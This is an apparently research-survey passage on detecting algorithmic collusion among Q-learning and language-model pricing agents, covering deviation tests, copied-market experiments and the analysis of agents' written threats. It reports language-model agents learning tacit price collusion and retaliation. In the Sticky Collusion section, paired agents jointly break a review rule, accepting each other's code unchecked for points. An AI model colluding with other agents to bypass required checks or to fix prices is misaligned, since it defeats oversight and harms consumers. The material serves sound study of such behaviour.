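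In 2020, Calvano and colleagues tried a similar swap and let the agents keep learning. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. If a regulator separated two colluding agents that kept learning, collusion might therefore fall only temporarily.

A collapse in prices with new partners shows that coordination depends on the particular pair, but it doesn't rule out punishment. If one grim-trigger agent expects a price of 1.78 and another expects 1.70, each will treat the other's price as a deviation and both will drop to the Nash price. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) notes another ambiguity in its own test with new partners, which could not separate adaptation to one partner from the disruption any new partner would cause.

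Agents that cannot punish may also pass the test. Eschenbaum and his co-authors trained agents that could see their own last price but not their rival's, so they could not punish a price cut. In some versions of the market, particularly those with higher costs, these agents learned to charge high prices and kept doing so with agents they had not trained with. Their rules were simple enough to work with any partner trained the same way.

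Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also paired each trained agent with a scripted grim-trigger player. They started from a cooperative price because grim trigger would otherwise have immediately punished the first price as a defection. Within four periods, 1,577 of the 2,048 agents (77%) undercut the scripted player and set off permanent punishment.

They take this as evidence that the agents have no working model of their opponent. But an agent cannot see grim trigger's threat until someone defects, and a frozen agent cannot learn from the punishment that follows. The result shows that most agents do not cooperate with just any cooperative partner. It is weaker evidence about whether their original partner's reactions had taught them not to undercut.

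The agents' prices against other scripted opponents are clearer evidence that they respond poorly to unfamiliar ones. Their price index averaged 0.12 against an opponent that always charged the Nash price and 0.22 against one that always charged the monopoly price. On average, the agents charged less than 5 cents more against the second opponent, whereas a firm maximising its current profit would charge about 19 cents more.

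### Finding the best reply to a frozen partner

Deterrence depends on whether an agent could do better against its actual partner. The usual forced deviation test covers only a single price cut, but a capable rival could plan several periods ahead, accounting for the partner's reactions.

With a frozen partner, an analyst can find the best such plan exactly. Let s be the previous period's pair of prices and r(s) the price that the partner will charge next. If the agent charges p, it earns a profit of π(p, r(s)), and (p, r(s)) becomes the new state. The highest total discounted profit it can earn from state s is therefore

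V(s) = max over p of [π(p, r(s)) + δ × V(p, r(s))].

The analyst starts with a guess for all 225 values of V, such as zero, and repeatedly uses the formula to replace them with better ones. At δ = 0.95, each round removes at least 5% of the largest remaining error, so 135 rounds reduce it to a thousandth or less of its original size. The analyst then compares V at the pair's settled prices with what the agent would earn by following its learned rule. In the two-price example above, the possible gain is zero for firm 1 and 9% for firm 2.

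Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of their pairs, but that the best plan would have raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. The median gain was 16.2% and the largest was 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents already played a best reply to their partner, and both agents did so in just one pair.

The average gain is surprisingly large. If both firms charged 1.775 and one could undercut forever without any response, it would earn only about 10% more. This suggests that some partners' reactions helped the deviator, perhaps by charging more than usual, although unequal prices within pairs could explain part of the difference.

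These gains are compatible with the average loss of only 0.2% that Calvano and colleagues found, because that figure covers only the states that arise in ordinary play. If changing a single move would not increase the agent's profit in any of the 225 states, then no plan that changes several moves would either. A profitable plan therefore means that the agent's rule picks a suboptimal move in at least one state, but that state may arise only after someone has deviated.

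The agents have poor rules for such states because they have had little practice there. As exploration fades, the agents visit fewer states, and many table entries keep their initial values or reflect only a handful of tries. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that high prices survive because the agents never try the profitable deviations. They predicted that a finer price grid would weaken coordination by spreading the same exploration over more states. When they increased the number of prices from 15 to 200, the price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. However, a shortage of practice would also make punishment harder to learn, so this result fits both explanations.

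The one-period test may still help explain how the high prices came about. Courthoud notes that late in training, an agent hardly ever explores in two successive periods. It therefore mostly tries cuts that last one period, then goes back to its usual rule. In most pairs, these cuts lose money. Such losses could have taught the agents to keep their prices high, even though they would not deter a rival that planned ahead. The evidence supports enforcement against one-period cuts in many pairs, but not against every deviation.

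*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes to detect and dismantle the punishments that colluding Q-learning agents learn. It treats the agents' rules as a version of Abreu's scheme, which has a punishment prepared for each firm that might deviate. In Abreu's theory, no deviation is profitable at any point. The trained pairs of agents almost never meet that standard, so removing their punishments may not be enough to bring prices down.

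Lopes de Moraes and De Losso acknowledge that they trained their main group for a fixed 2 million periods, with a restart from random prices every 10,000, whereas Calvano and colleagues trained without restarts until the agents' choices were stable. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs by the original method, the best plan still gained 10.4% on average, less than in the main group. Four of the five agents they tested against grim trigger undercut it. They also acknowledge that five pairs are too few to show how common large gains are under the original method.

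Their conclusions also apply to only one type of agent, one demand formula and one discount factor. Experimenters can test neural-network agents, such as those in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, with forced price rises, scripted opponents and new partners. But the argument that prices must repeat relies on a finite set of states, so it does not apply to agents that can choose any price in a range.

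### Retraining one agent

When an analyst cannot read the partner's Q-table, a learning algorithm can search for a better reply to the partner's strategy. Courthoud let two Q-learning agents settle, then froze one and retrained the other, starting with a high exploration rate. The retrained agent learned to earn more, both in the standard game and when the agents could see only their own last price. As a placebo, he retrained an agent against a partner that always charged the Nash price, and its profits did not rise.

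Courthoud proposes this as a test for collusion, but it would miss the most effective kind. If the frozen partner plays grim trigger and the agent is patient, the agent's best reply is to keep cooperating, so retraining brings no gain. Competitive agents would also gain nothing from retraining. The test also flagged agents that could not see their rival's price and so could not have punished a price cut. A gain from retraining shows that the original agent was not fully deterred. If prices are high and a thorough search finds no gain, that would be evidence that the agent was fully deterred.

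Retraining in a live market would be expensive, and the other firms would have to stop their agents from learning in the meantime. Courthoud therefore tried a version that uses one firm's log. For each combination of previous prices and current price, he took the most recent recorded profit and the prices that followed, and calculated the best rule from them. The new rule charged more competitive prices if the agents had been colluding, and was the same as the old one if the rival had always charged the Nash price. But in the standard game its profits were not significantly higher, which Courthoud attributes to overfitting. The method also needs a log with enough exploration to show how rivals respond to unusual prices.

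### Choosing controls

The choice of controls depends on which explanations are still plausible and how much access the investigator has.

| Control | What it can rule out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze both agents before the price cut | Continued learning as the cause of the rival's response | Ability to run both agents with learning switched off |
| Force each agent to cheat in turn | Punishment by both agents, if one does not respond | Ability to run both agents and override their prices |
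| Force a price rise | A general reaction to any disturbance, if the rival punishes only cuts | Ability to run both agents and override their prices |
| Retrain without memory or with a low δ | Failed learning as the whole explanation, if prices become competitive | The training method and a simulated market |
| Run random policies | Chance as the reason prices return, if trained agents return much more often | A simulated market and the format of the agents' tables |
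| Write punishing rules by hand | The objection that the agents could not represent punishment | A simulated market and the format of the agents' tables |
| Pair agents with strangers | Coordination that works with any partner, if prices collapse | Frozen agents from several separate training runs |
| Calculate the exact best reply | Full deterrence, if another plan earns more | The partner's complete rule and the profit formula |
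| Retrain one agent against a frozen partner | Full deterrence, if the retrained agent earns more | Long runs against the partner, or a log with plenty of exploration |

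## Testing language-model agents in copied markets

Once an experimenter freezes two Q-learning agents, their last pair of prices determines everything they do next, so any change after a forced price cut must come from the cut. Agents built on language models are harder to test. They usually pick their answers partly at random, so the same agent may charge different prices in two identical situations. They also respond to a longer history. In Tran and Yu's experiments, each prompted agent saw up to 30 past periods and a note it had written to itself. If such an agent lowers its price after a rival's cut, the cause could be the cut, chance, or a decline that had already begun.

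### Two copies of one market

Tran and Yu separate these causes by running the market twice from the same point. They save the state of the market, the agents' histories and notes, and the random draws still to come. They then override one agent's price for a single period in one copy and leave the other unchanged. A decline that had already begun appears in both copies, so subtracting one from the other removes it.

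Shared random seeds remove most of the remaining random variation between the copies. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, and here each call to the model gets a seed that depends only on the session, the agent and the period. An agent that receives the same prompt in both copies should therefore give the same answer, and the copies diverge only once the forced price appears in the agents' histories. Without shared seeds, chance might move the rival's price by about 5 cents in each copy independently. The difference between the copies would then vary by about 7 cents, which is a large error if the forced cut is only 18 cents.

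Their example uses a cut of that size. Both firms charge 1.81 in the standard pricing game, and the experimenter lowers one firm's price by 10%, to 1.63. The rival's response is the difference between its next prices in the two copies, divided by the size of the cut. The last column below gives the change in the deviator's discounted profit, in units of one-period Nash profit, if both firms return to 1.81 after the rival's one-period response.

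| Rival's behaviour | Its next price | Response per unit of the cut | Effect on the deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the cut | 1.81 | 0 | +0.18 |
| Follows at the best-response baseline | 1.73 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| Matches the cut in full | 1.63 | 1 | −0.24 |

The 1.73 comes from the demand formula. The most profitable reply falls by 8 cents, from about 1.62 against a price of 1.81 to about 1.54 against 1.63. With the average baseline in one of the main experiments, 0.37, the rival would charge 1.74. The cut only breaks even against such a rival, even though the rival isn't punishing anyone. An unprofitable cut is therefore weak evidence of punishment at these prices, and the size of the rival's response matters more.

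Even a large response may not be punishment. As in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, a firm that charged its usual price out of habit might start maximising current profit after the cut. Its price here would drop to 1.54, a response of about 1.5 per unit. Comparing the copies shows that the cut caused the response, but the experimenter needs other checks to rule out a switch to maximising current profit.

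### Checking the test

Tran and Yu first ran the procedure without forcing anyone to deviate. They used their second setting, a trading market where informed traders choose how heavily to trade on what they know. Heavy trading moves the price against everyone, so a cartel of traders would hold back. With a model running on their own machines, the rival's orders were identical in the two copies in 94% to 98% of calls. With a model called through OpenAI's interface, where seeds work only on a best-effort basis, the figure was 23% to 45%. The average difference between the copies was still close to zero, so poor matching makes the estimates noisier but doesn't bias them.

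They also ran placebos, such as short-sighted agents, which maximise only current profit and so have no reason to punish. If a short-sighted agent responds to a cut as strongly as the original agent does, the response is probably not an attempt to deter future cuts. This comparison is also the best check on the sudden switch to profit-maximising described above, because a short-sighted agent should make that switch too.

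Another check changes the currency so that costs, prices and what customers will pay all rise tenfold. The market is otherwise the same, so every equilibrium keeps the same price index. The Nash price becomes 14.73 and the monopoly price 19.25. An agent that always adds 0.50 to its cost charges 1.50 at the original scale and 10.50 at the new one, so its index falls from 0.06 to −0.94, which exposes the fixed rule. But an agent that always doubles its cost has an index of 1.17 at both scales, so this check can miss a fixed rule.

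Finally, the test should catch agents that are known to punish. One was the Qwen3-8B agent whose prices had been too steady for the regression to work, which was instructed to answer any substantial cut with one period at the Nash price. It lowered its price by 1.72 per unit of a forced cut, and the cut lost more than two periods' Nash profit. Traders instructed to punish also responded when they could see each other's orders. When they could see only total order volume, they often punished random noise, and their response to a real deviation was too small to detect. A null result is therefore much less informative in a market where agents can't see who has cheated, which is the situation Green and Porter modelled.

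### What small models learned from different rivals

Tran and Yu used reinforcement learning to train small open models, mainly Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices. Their algorithm, GRPO, runs games in groups of eight and makes an answer more likely if it earned more than the group's average. An answer gets credit for the profits that follow it, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per period, so the agents could in principle learn that cheating brings retaliation or that retaliation is profitable. Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and did not respond to its rival.

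They trained the model against three kinds of rival and then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself:

| Training rival | Usual price | Profit relative to Nash | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on the deviator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| A cheater (first training run) | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

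The model learned from training against a copy of itself to set its price 0.50 above its cost, whatever its rival did. The forced price cut lost money only because 1.50 is so close to the Nash price that cutting it could not increase profit.

The tit-for-tat rival charged whatever the agent had charged in the previous period. Against it, the far-sighted agent learned to keep its price high, while a short-sighted version undercut until both firms were near the Nash price. The difference shows that the far-sighted agent learned to hold back because its rival would copy any cut. It never learned to copy cuts itself, because tit-for-tat never cuts first. All three training runs produced agents of this kind, which Tran and Yu class as deterred.

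A deterred agent no longer faces a threat when it is paired with a copy of itself. It could gain 0.39 by cutting its price, but it doesn't. It learned to charge a high price because of the threat, and it now keeps the price high out of habit. An agent that kept learning might discover that its new partner never retaliates.

The cheater was a scripted rival that charged the monopoly price but, from the third period on, cut it by 10% to 25% about half the time. The agent could stop the cheating for ten periods by starting a price war, which required charging at least 0.1 less than both the Nash price and the cheater's price. The agent would have earned about 5% more by holding the monopoly price and answering each cut with a price war than by matching the cuts. The agents didn't learn this strategy in any of the nine training runs, and learned to copy the cheater's price instead.

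The problem was that the model rarely tried a price war. It did so only 5 to 23 times per run, in about 40,000 replies to a price cut, and GRPO can reinforce only what the model tries. Matching was much easier to discover because the rival's last price appears in the prompt and copying it is rewarded in the next period. Q-learning agents, which try every price, learned to wage price wars in 49 of 50 runs but needed 30 times as much experience.

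### Deterred and enforcing agents at the same prices

Two copies of the first cheater-trained agent charge the same price as two deterred agents and earn almost the same profit. The difference appears only when an agent cheats by cutting its price. The cheater-trained agent matches the cut, which makes cheating unprofitable, so the pair enforces its high price. This enforcement is a side effect of training. The agent learned to copy prices because that was a good way to exploit a cheater.

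In a mixed pair where both agents charged 2.00, Tran and Yu's test identified the cheater-trained agent as the enforcer. When the deterred agent cut its price, the cheater-trained agent matched it, and the cut lost 0.49. When the cheater-trained agent cut its price, the deterred agent did nothing, and the cut gained 0.40.

The enforcement was fragile. In seven of the nine runs, copies of the agent held a high price and matched a 10% cut in full. In the other two, prices collapsed when the agent met its copy. The cut lost money in only four of the nine runs, and only narrowly in two of those. With so few runs, the true share in which the cut loses money could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Other small models trained against the same cheater enforced high prices in three of nine runs.

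Matching can fail to deter price cuts when both firms play tit-for-tat. If A cuts its price for one period, B copies the cut in the next, A copies B in the one after, and the two keep alternating. A gains 0.395 in each period when it is the cheaper firm and loses 0.434 in each period when B is. If the alternation never ends, the cut is unprofitable only when the discount factor is above 0.91, because the gain comes first. At 0.95, A would lose 0.18 in total. But over the nine periods that Tran and Yu count, A is the cheaper firm five times and comes out 0.20 ahead. Whether a test finds that matching deters cuts can therefore depend on how many periods it counts.

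Whether a price cut is profitable also depends on its size. A price of 2.00 is above the monopoly level, so a small cut is profitable even if the rival matches it. In the runs where the pair held a high price, cuts of up to 5% generally raised profit and cuts of 20% reduced it. The agents enforce their price only against large cuts, so a rival could lower it in small steps.

### Punishment that appears only in some situations

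Tran and Yu next forced the missing price wars into training. They replaced one in ten of the agent's replies to a cheat with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen the war itself. The agents in all four runs learned to wage price wars, which made up 30% to 58% of their own replies by the end. When Tran and Yu left the forced wars out of the updates, the agent didn't learn them.

In three of the four runs, the agents fought price wars mainly in situations like those in training. Copies of the first agent normally charged 2.00 and responded to a cut from that price only by matching it. But when the experimenters first held both copies at the monopoly price, from which the cheater had cut in training, a 20% cut set off a price war that cost the deviator nearly four periods' Nash profit. The third agent had trained on 16-period games, with the period number given in the prompt.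 A 20% cut in period 3 started a price war between its copies, but the same cut in period 51 did not. A test that starts only from the agents' usual prices, or only late in a session, could miss a severe punishment that the agent has learned.

Like any test that uses one-period cuts, this one can miss an agent that punishes only persistent cheating. The results also depend on the prompt. When the prompt included the line "Reference price: 1.34", most of the trained Qwen3-0.6B agents opened at that price, although they never did so without it. The trained models were small and played about 100,000 periods each, and larger models or longer training might produce strategies that didn't appear in these runs.

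The method also needs a market that someone can copy. For a deployed agent, Tran and Yu suggest replicating its market in a sandbox or comparing deviations across similar markets, though the comparison would give less precise results.

### Prompted models

Most language-model agents in use get their task from a prompt and have no special training in the market. Tran and Yu tested nine such models in the pricing game, and only OpenAI's GPT-5.2 punished. Several of the others reached high prices through rules tied to the numbers in the prompt. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, had a price index of 0.85 at the original currency scale and −0.09 when all amounts were ten times larger. One other model, Qwen3-32B, responded to price cuts by more than the baseline, but so did its short-sighted version.

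In the trading market, no model punished unless instructed to. Two of 140 tests showed a response significantly above zero, and about three would be expected by chance. The collusion index was also badly misleading in this market. Traders using Qwen3-8B placed orders of about the same size regardless of how much other trading there was, so the same pair scored −5.1 (far more competitive than Nash) in a thin market and 1.37 (beyond the cartel level) in a busy one.

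The GPT-5.2 agents played under the protocol of Fish and colleagues and could keep plans and insights in files. After a forced 10% price cut, the rival lowered its own price by an average of 1.01 units for each unit of the cut across eight sessions, compared with a baseline of 0.37. Short-sighted GPT-5.2 agents lowered theirs by 0.45 units. The imperfect seeds did not produce the response, because the rival's prices in the two copies differed by less than 1% of the cut on average in the period of the cut, before the rival could have seen it.

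Yet only two of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions settled at cartel-like prices, and average profit was not significantly above the Nash level. The average loss from cutting the price was 0.49, but the margin of error was 0.62, so the cut might have been profitable. Tran and Yu class a prompted agent as punishing if its response clearly exceeds the baseline and the deviation is not clearly profitable. This is a weaker requirement than the one they set for the trained pairs, where the deviation must be shown to reduce profit.

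They therefore rebuilt the two cartel-like sessions from the saved prices and notes and forced six more price cuts in each. The rival matched the cuts almost exactly, and they lost an average of 0.28 in one session and 0.41 in the other. In one of these sessions, they also changed the sentence in the prompt that set the agents' goal, so that only current profit counted. The history and written plans stayed the same, including a plan to match price cuts, but the rival now followed cuts by only 0.40, close to the baseline of 0.43.

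This is strong evidence that matching depended on the agents' concern for future profit, because everything else in the prompt was the same. It also counts against the idea that GPT-5.2 begins to maximise current profit when a cut disturbs it, since an agent told to do that responded much less. However, the short-sighted test used only four cuts in one session, and the cuts lost 0.29 there too, because the deviator's own later prices changed. The evidence for punishment is therefore the size of the rival's response, and the lost profit adds little. It is unclear whether other models would behave the same way with the same planning files and as much reasoning. The smaller gpt-oss-20b did not punish even at high reasoning effort.

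### Two verdicts on Q-learning agents

Tran and Yu also ran their test on Q-learning agents in the pricing game and classed them as punishers. In the same month, October 2026, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso concluded that such agents have no punishment scheme. The two studies used the same game and learning method, and where they ran similar tests, they found similar things:

| | Tran and Yu | Lopes de Moraes and De Losso |
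|---|---|---|
| Pairs of agents | 100 | 1,024 |
| Rival's reaction to a one-period cut | Cuts its price by about 1.3 per unit | Cuts its price in 99% of pairs |
| Effect of the cut, in periods of Nash profit | −0.87 | −0.78 |
| Rival's reaction to a one-period price rise | Cuts its price by about 1.3 per unit | Cuts its price in 94% of pairs |
| Most profitable plan against the rival | Not tested | Gains 17.5% on average |

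The disagreement is about what a punishment has to achieve. Tran and Yu test whether the rival reacts more strongly than ordinary competition would explain, and whether the tested price cut is unprofitable. They accept any rule that meets both conditions, including one that only copies prices. They note that Q-learning agents respond to any departure from their usual prices, but do not disqualify them for it. They also found that short-sighted Q-learning agents did not respond significantly to price cuts or rises, so the response depends on training agents to value future profits.

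Lopes de Moraes and De Losso apply a stricter standard, which requires a punishment scheme to make even the best-planned deviation unprofitable. They call the deterrence "incomplete" by that standard. They suggest that the pairs resemble a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each side's expectations are right about everything that happens in ordinary play but may be wrong about anything else.

Both sets of results can therefore be true. The one-period result is relevant if rivals are likely to experiment with brief price cuts, as learning agents do, but the result about the best plan is more useful for predicting whether high prices would survive a capable competitor.

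The cheater-trained language models would fail the stricter standard too, since even a small price cut was profitable against them. No one has measured how much a capable rival could gain against GPT-5.2. The exact calculation used for Q-learning agents is impractical here, because a language model's state includes pages of prices and notes. An investigator would have to train a rival instead, and if it found no profitable plan, that might only mean it was poorly trained.

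### Resuming a saved history under new conditions

Besides forcing a deviation in a copy of a saved session, an experimenter can change one condition that might be sustaining cooperation, such as GPT-5.2's goal, and see whether the cooperation continues. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) made this kind of change with pairs of agents that were breaking a rule together. The setting was not a market and no agent was forced to deviate, so the experiments can show what keeps joint misconduct going but do not directly test for retaliation.

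The two agents each check a piece of computer code and then judge the other's work. They may accept it only after reading the complete log of what the other did, but the logs are far too long for the 200-character messages they can send, so they can obey this rule only by rejecting the work. Each correct judgement earns both agents 10 points. Because the work is usually sound, the agents usually earn more points by breaking the rule and accepting it. If an agent rejects sound work, neither agent earns the points for that judgement.

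Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both agents accept. He saved each pair's history after the second collusive episode, then resumed it several times, changing one thing each time. He used 15 histories for each of three models. Each comparison is between continuations of the same history, but these could still differ by chance because the agents had no shared random seeds.

| Change to the saved history | GPT-6-Luna: both accept | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash: both accept | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite: both accept |
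|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward continues, but each acceptance without the log costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Reward stops and both agents' memories are wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward tests whether the agents cooperate for the sake of future points. Once there are no points to lose, a partner can't punish anyone by rejecting their work, so fear of retaliation is a poor explanation for why the agents kept accepting each other's work. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the reward was needed to start the behaviour but not to maintain it. In a small pilot with a different task, however, telling GPT-6-Luna that the reward had stopped ended collusion in 24 of 25 episodes.

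Replacing one agent tests whether the behaviour depends on the partner. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted, but the remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. By contrast, coordination between Q-learning agents collapses when one gets a new partner. Cahyono suggests that the language models had learned to treat a summary as sufficient evidence and could apply that belief to anyone's work.

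The remaining agent may not have known that the newcomer was rejecting its work, because the feedback on each verdict stopped along with the reward. The version in which the reward continued is a better test of retaliation, because agents learned after each episode whether they had been paid and why. In that version, none of the models retaliated as consistently as tit-for-tat would have. The GPT-6-Luna newcomers accepted 40% of the time. If the remaining agents had copied the newcomers' previous verdicts, as tit-for-tat does, they would have accepted at most 60% of the time, but they accepted 75%. Under tit-for-tat, the remaining agents would have accepted at most 80% of the time for DeepSeek and 70% for Gemini, but they accepted 99% and 81%.

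When the reward stayed in place, replacing one agent did not stop collusion for long. Collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new, and in 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek agents began colluding so quickly that having one experienced partner made no difference.

Wiping both memories tests whether the behaviour depends on the agents' record of past episodes, and the zeros in the table show that it does. Partial wipes were less reliable. When Cahyono removed the past chat, the private reflections or the reasons for past verdicts, collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing record. In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, despite their more recent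 joint acceptances.

In a final change, the experimenters lifted the limit on message length, which made the rule possible to follow. They then planted faulty work. The agents that had been colluding rejected it in 133 of 135 cases, so they had not formed a habit of accepting everything.

Cahyono tried the same approach in two simulated markets, and neither gave a usable result. In the standard pricing game, new GPT-6-Luna agents began above the monopoly price. Replacing a colluding firm therefore ended the collusive pricing by pushing prices up, so the experiment could not show whether competition would have returned. In an auction with five buyers and five sellers, every seller asked the same price in every round. Each seller had only one item to sell per round and so gained nothing by undercutting. Even wiping the sellers' memories did not change prices. Studying price-fixing with saved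 histories would require a market in which new agents start out competing.

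## What agents write about threats and price wars

The GPT-5.2 agents that matched price cuts had also written plans to do so. Text like this can reveal a threat before an agent carries it out. But an agent may write about a price war because it is trying to avoid one, plans to start one, or is repeating a common topic in business writing.

### Separating threats from other statements

To make a threat, an agent tells another what it will do if the other takes some action. The threat can deter the other agent only if it arrives. A search for "price war" also finds other kinds of statement:

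| Kind | Example | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Threat to a rival | "If you go below 1.80, I will match you." | An attempt to deter |
| Private plan | "If they cut, match the cut next round." | Willingness to punish |
| Prediction | "If I cut, they will cut too." | Being deterred |
| Promise | "I will not go below 1.80." | An attempt to coordinate |
| Justification | "I cut my price because they broke our deal." | How the agent explains itself afterwards |

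For each statement about a threat or price war, a coder records who wrote it, who could read it, what condition it sets, what response it describes, and whether the agent wrote it before or after acting. The coder also records the size of the response, because "if you cut, I will cut" can describe ordinary competition as well. Tran and Yu found a rule to match a lower price in 9 of 16 final plan files from far-sighted GPT-5.2 runs, but also in 3 of 12 from short-sighted runs, where the agent had no reason to punish. Outside the far-sighted GPT-5.2 runs, these rules mostly applied near the Nash price, where matching is close to the best reply.

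Searching for conditional sentences is not a reliable way to find threats. In one version of their trading market, Tran and Yu let each agent send a short message every period. Ten messages from Mistral-7B had the form "if you … I will", but five only announced the opposite trade, such as buying if the other agent sold, and the other five were taunts. Qwen3-8B proposed acting together in about 80% of its messages and never threatened anyone.

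### Checking the coders

Researchers usually have a language model do most of the labelling, because there can be hundreds of thousands of notes to read. Tran and Yu gave GPT-5.4-mini 4,650 notes and reasoning traces from the trading market and asked it six yes-or-no questions about each. One question was whether the trader considered punishing a rival, considered being punished, or reacted to a broken agreement. A "yes" could mean a plan to punish, fear of punishment or a complaint, so a study of threats would need to split the question.

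They also searched everything the traders wrote for keywords. Traders who had no instruction to punish used the word "punish" 48 times in 382,700 notes and traces, always referring to the market, for example when a large order got a bad price.

Two people then labelled 100 of the texts independently. Simple percentage agreement is misleading when a label is rare, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

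κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

One person found punishment in eight texts and the other in seven. They disagreed about one text, so their observed agreement was 99%. Chance agreement was 0.08 × 0.07 + 0.92 × 0.93, or 86%, so κ was 0.93. On another question, one person said "yes" twice and the other never did. They agreed on 98% of the texts, but chance agreement was also 98%, so κ was zero.

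For cooperation, κ was 0.79. The two people disagreed about traders that checked a rival's past orders for a breach without mentioning any agreement. Clearer written instructions could settle such cases.

The model had a recall of 1.00 for punishment, meaning it found every case that either human labeller found. Its precision was 0.75, so about a quarter of the cases it flagged were wrong. But with only about eight true cases, a model that misses a quarter of such statements would still have a 10% chance of catching all eight.

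A sample can also miss rare threats. Tran and Yu had the model read 150 responses per run. If 1% of an agent's responses contain a threat, a sample of that size has a 22% chance of containing none. Even among traders instructed to punish, the model detected discussion of punishment in only 38% of responses.

### Price wars in GPT-4's plans

Fish and colleagues took the plans that their GPT-4 agents wrote in the standard pricing game and split them into 88,419 sentences, of which 239 mentioned a price war. They sorted these by meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. They averaged the embeddings of four sentences about avoiding a price war, and separately those of four sentences about starting one. They then checked which average each of the 239 sentences was closer to, and 221 were closer to the one for avoiding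 a price war.

Agents given the profit prompt, which led to higher prices, mentioned price wars in 3.3 of every 1,000 sentences, compared with 2.1 for agents given the sales prompt. This fits the idea that fear of a price war kept prices high.

Fish and colleagues tested the sorting method on few sentences. It classified 14 correctly, but they had used eight of those to build the two averages, so only six were independent tests. The method also has only two categories, so it can't distinguish a prediction that a rival will retaliate from other reasons for avoiding a price war.

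Agents that write more about price wars do not necessarily set higher prices. In a later experiment, Fish and colleagues changed the sales prompt to tell agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. Plans were then 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars, but the average price hardly changed (1.685, compared with 1.689). They suggest that even an instruction to care less about the future may have made the agents write about it more.

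### Implanting a plan

To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues used a method they call implantation. They reset a finished run to just before one of periods 2 to 13, replaced one agent's plans with a single sentence about avoiding a price war, erased its separate file of insights, and let it choose a price. The market history stayed the same. They did this with three different sentences, for both agents in all 42 runs and at each of the 12 periods, which gave 3,024 prices to compare with the originals. They also implanted four sentences about undercutting the competitor. The table shows the average price changes, with the difference between the two types of implant in the last row.

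| Implanted text | Profit prompt | Sales prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.020 | +0.058 | +0.039 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.050 | −0.025 | −0.038 |
| Difference | 0.070 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

The increase of 0.039 is about 9% of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Fish and colleagues think the effect was smaller under the profit prompt because those agents were already inclined to avoid price wars.

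However, losing its old plans and insights could change an agent's price whatever the new sentence says. If that loss lowered prices under the profit prompt and raised them under the sales prompt, it would produce the same pattern. The last row largely avoids this problem because it compares two implants that erased the same notes at the same points, and the difference between them is similar for both prompts. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the content of a plan affects the next price, but weaker evidence that the two groups of agents had different inclinations.

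It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the mention of price wars. One of the implanted sentences began "Avoid drastic price drops", which might keep prices up even without that mention. A useful control would give the same advice for a different reason, such as protecting the brand. The experiment also measured only the next price, early in each run, so it doesn't show how much reasoning about price wars contributed to the high prices at the end.

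Even if the agents feared price wars, they might not have been willing to start one. Fish and colleagues relied on their price regression for evidence of retaliation, but it can't separate punishment from ordinary competition. A direct test would implant a plan to retaliate, force the rival to cut its price, and compare the agent's response with the best-response baseline. Tran and Yu's short-sighted test of GPT-5.2 showed that a written plan to match price cuts is not enough to produce retaliation.

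Asking a model what it would do may be no more reliable. Fish and colleagues show an exchange from October 2024 in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4, said it would not help a seller collude.

### Comparing stated causes with behaviour

Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested whether agents that describe their pricing accurately also price competitively. They ran nine language models in the standard pricing game, in runs of 300 rounds, and had each agent reason step by step before choosing a price.

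To score structure, they had another model list every causal claim in the reasoning, such as that the competitor's price affects the agent's own. Claims that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds became arrows in a graph of stated causes. They estimated a second graph from prices, demand and profits, using two statistical methods. The main one tests for Granger causality, which means that adding one quantity's past values improves predictions of another over using the other's own past alone. The structure score is higher when the two graphs share more links and the arrows point the same way.

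Intent divergence compares how often agents' reasoning and prices are labelled competitive, cooperative or neutral. Word lists determine the label for each round's reasoning. A price is competitive if it is clearly below the rival's last price, cooperative if it is clearly above, and neutral otherwise. The score runs from 0, when the labels occur in identical shares in the reasoning and the prices, to 1, when the shares don't overlap.

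| Model (two-firm game) | Profit index | Structure score | Intent divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
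| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

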